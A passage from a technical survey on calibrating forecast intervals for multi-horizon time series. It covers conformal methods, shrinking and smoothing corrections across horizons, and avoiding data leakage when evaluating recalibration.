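CP-Traj had a smaller calibration error than ordinary adaptive conformal inference on all four datasets. For weekly flu hospitalisations up to four weeks ahead, the error averaged over eleven nominal levels was 0.037 instead of 0.073. Adding a preference for wider intervals at longer horizons improved calibration further. But two other methods gave much narrower flu intervals, about 800 admissions wide on average instead of 2,838. Each flu series also covered only about 50 weeks, which is short for a method with a long-run guarantee.

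CP-Traj is still designed for coverage averaged over the horizons, whereas He and Yang target path coverage, which requires the whole path to fall inside one region. They divide the squared error at each horizon by its recent average and take the mean of these ratios over all horizons. The region contains every path whose mean ratio is below a chosen quantile of past mean ratios.

Using a single region for all twelve months avoids twelve separate corrections, but it constrains each month only loosely. If the errors were normal and independent, a 90% region would include a path that matched the forecast exactly for eleven months and missed it by 4.3 standard deviations in the twelfth.

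### Small samples at long horizons

A correction is only as accurate as the coverage estimate it is based on. For a random walk, 120 overlapping twelve-month forecasts give about as much information about coverage as 21 independent ones. If the economist uses them to correct her 90% intervals, the true coverage of the new intervals will have a standard deviation of about 6 points. With 120 independent one-month errors, the standard deviation would be less than 3 points. If her uncorrected twelve-month intervals truly cover 86%, correcting them will probably do more harm than good.

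The bias estimates in *Bias-Corrected Adaptive Conformal Inference for Multi-Horizon Time Series Forecasting* had the same problem. On the weather data, their standard deviation was 0.17 at one step and 1.42 at twelve steps.

One option is to apply only part of the measured correction. If true coverage errors are typically about 5 points in either direction, a standard formula based on the variances of the true errors and the noise would keep about 77% of the correction at one month and 37% at twelve. Wu and Griffin (2026), in *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions*, use related ideas for one-step forecasts. Their fixed maps shrink towards no change when data are scarce. Their time-varying maps combine five versions that adapt at different speeds, including one that never changes anything, and give more weight to those that have recently performed well.

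Smoothing across neighbouring horizons is another compromise. The forecaster might replace the correction at ten months with the average of those at nine, ten and eleven. If the three estimates were independent, this would reduce the correction's standard deviation by 42%. But they depend largely on the same shocks. With a correlation of 0.9 between them, the reduction is only 3%. Smoothing can still prevent odd jumps in interval width from one month to the next. It can also make the corrections less accurate if the true error changes quickly, as it did between hours of the day in Seattle, so forecasters should average hourly corrections only across horizons at similar hours.

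*Spatial forecast postprocessing (2022)* smoothed corrections to temperature forecasts across locations. Smoothing helped at all lead times when the method accounted for how the errors in the estimated corrections were related. When the method ignored this relationship, the smoothed corrections did worse than the unsmoothed ones at lead times beyond five days.

A forecaster could also fit one model to all horizons and include the horizon as an input. In *Leveraging deterministic weather forecasts for in-situ probabilistic temperature predictions via deep learning (2024)*, neural networks trained this way tended to improve forecasts only at the middle lead times, while specialised models did better at the shortest and longest.

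*Probabilistic forecasting via post-processing prediction errors* estimates the shape of the distribution from one-step errors and widens it using the forecasting model's own formula, so nothing has to be estimated from long-horizon errors. In the study's test on monthly series, this improved the continuous ranked probability score by up to 4.6% on average over the twelve horizons. The best way to estimate the shape changed with the horizon, and some versions did worse than no correction at the longest horizons. Any fault in the formula also carries over to the corrected forecasts, so the method can't fix intervals that widen at the wrong rate.

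### Fitting on the past and judging on the future

An evaluator should fit every correction on earlier data and judge it on later data. Both the forecasts and the outcomes used for fitting must come from before the test begins. If testing starts at the 60th monthly origin, 59 one-month forecasts have outcomes by then, but only 48 twelve-month forecasts do. Fitting the correction on the other eleven would use outcomes from the test period.

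Decker and Tresp also repeated their experiment with calibration windows drawn at random from the whole record.

| Result of isotonic recalibration | Earliest windows used for fitting | Random windows used for fitting |
|---|---|---|
| Change in pooled PCE | −37% | −67% |
| Change in average PCE | −19% | −35% |
| Change in quantile-conditioned error | −15% | −24% |
| Model–dataset pairs with a lower average PCE | 62% | 80% |

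A random split mixes the two sets of windows in time, so the map is fitted to periods just before and just after those it corrects. In practice, a forecaster would not have data from the later periods. Even the figures in the first column may be somewhat optimistic, because 11 of the 42 configurations have only one window per series, and for these the map was fitted to a random fifth of the series instead. If those series share shocks with the rest, the map was fitted to some of the same conditions it was tested on.

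The evaluator then has to measure coverage at each horizon again, because a correction can work well at some horizons and poorly at others. *Parametric model for post-processing visibility ensemble forecasts (2023)* tested four ways of correcting visibility forecasts. The corrected intervals had a nominal level of about 96%, and their coverage differed from it by 3.2 to 3.6 percentage points on average. With all four methods, coverage still fell as the lead time increased.
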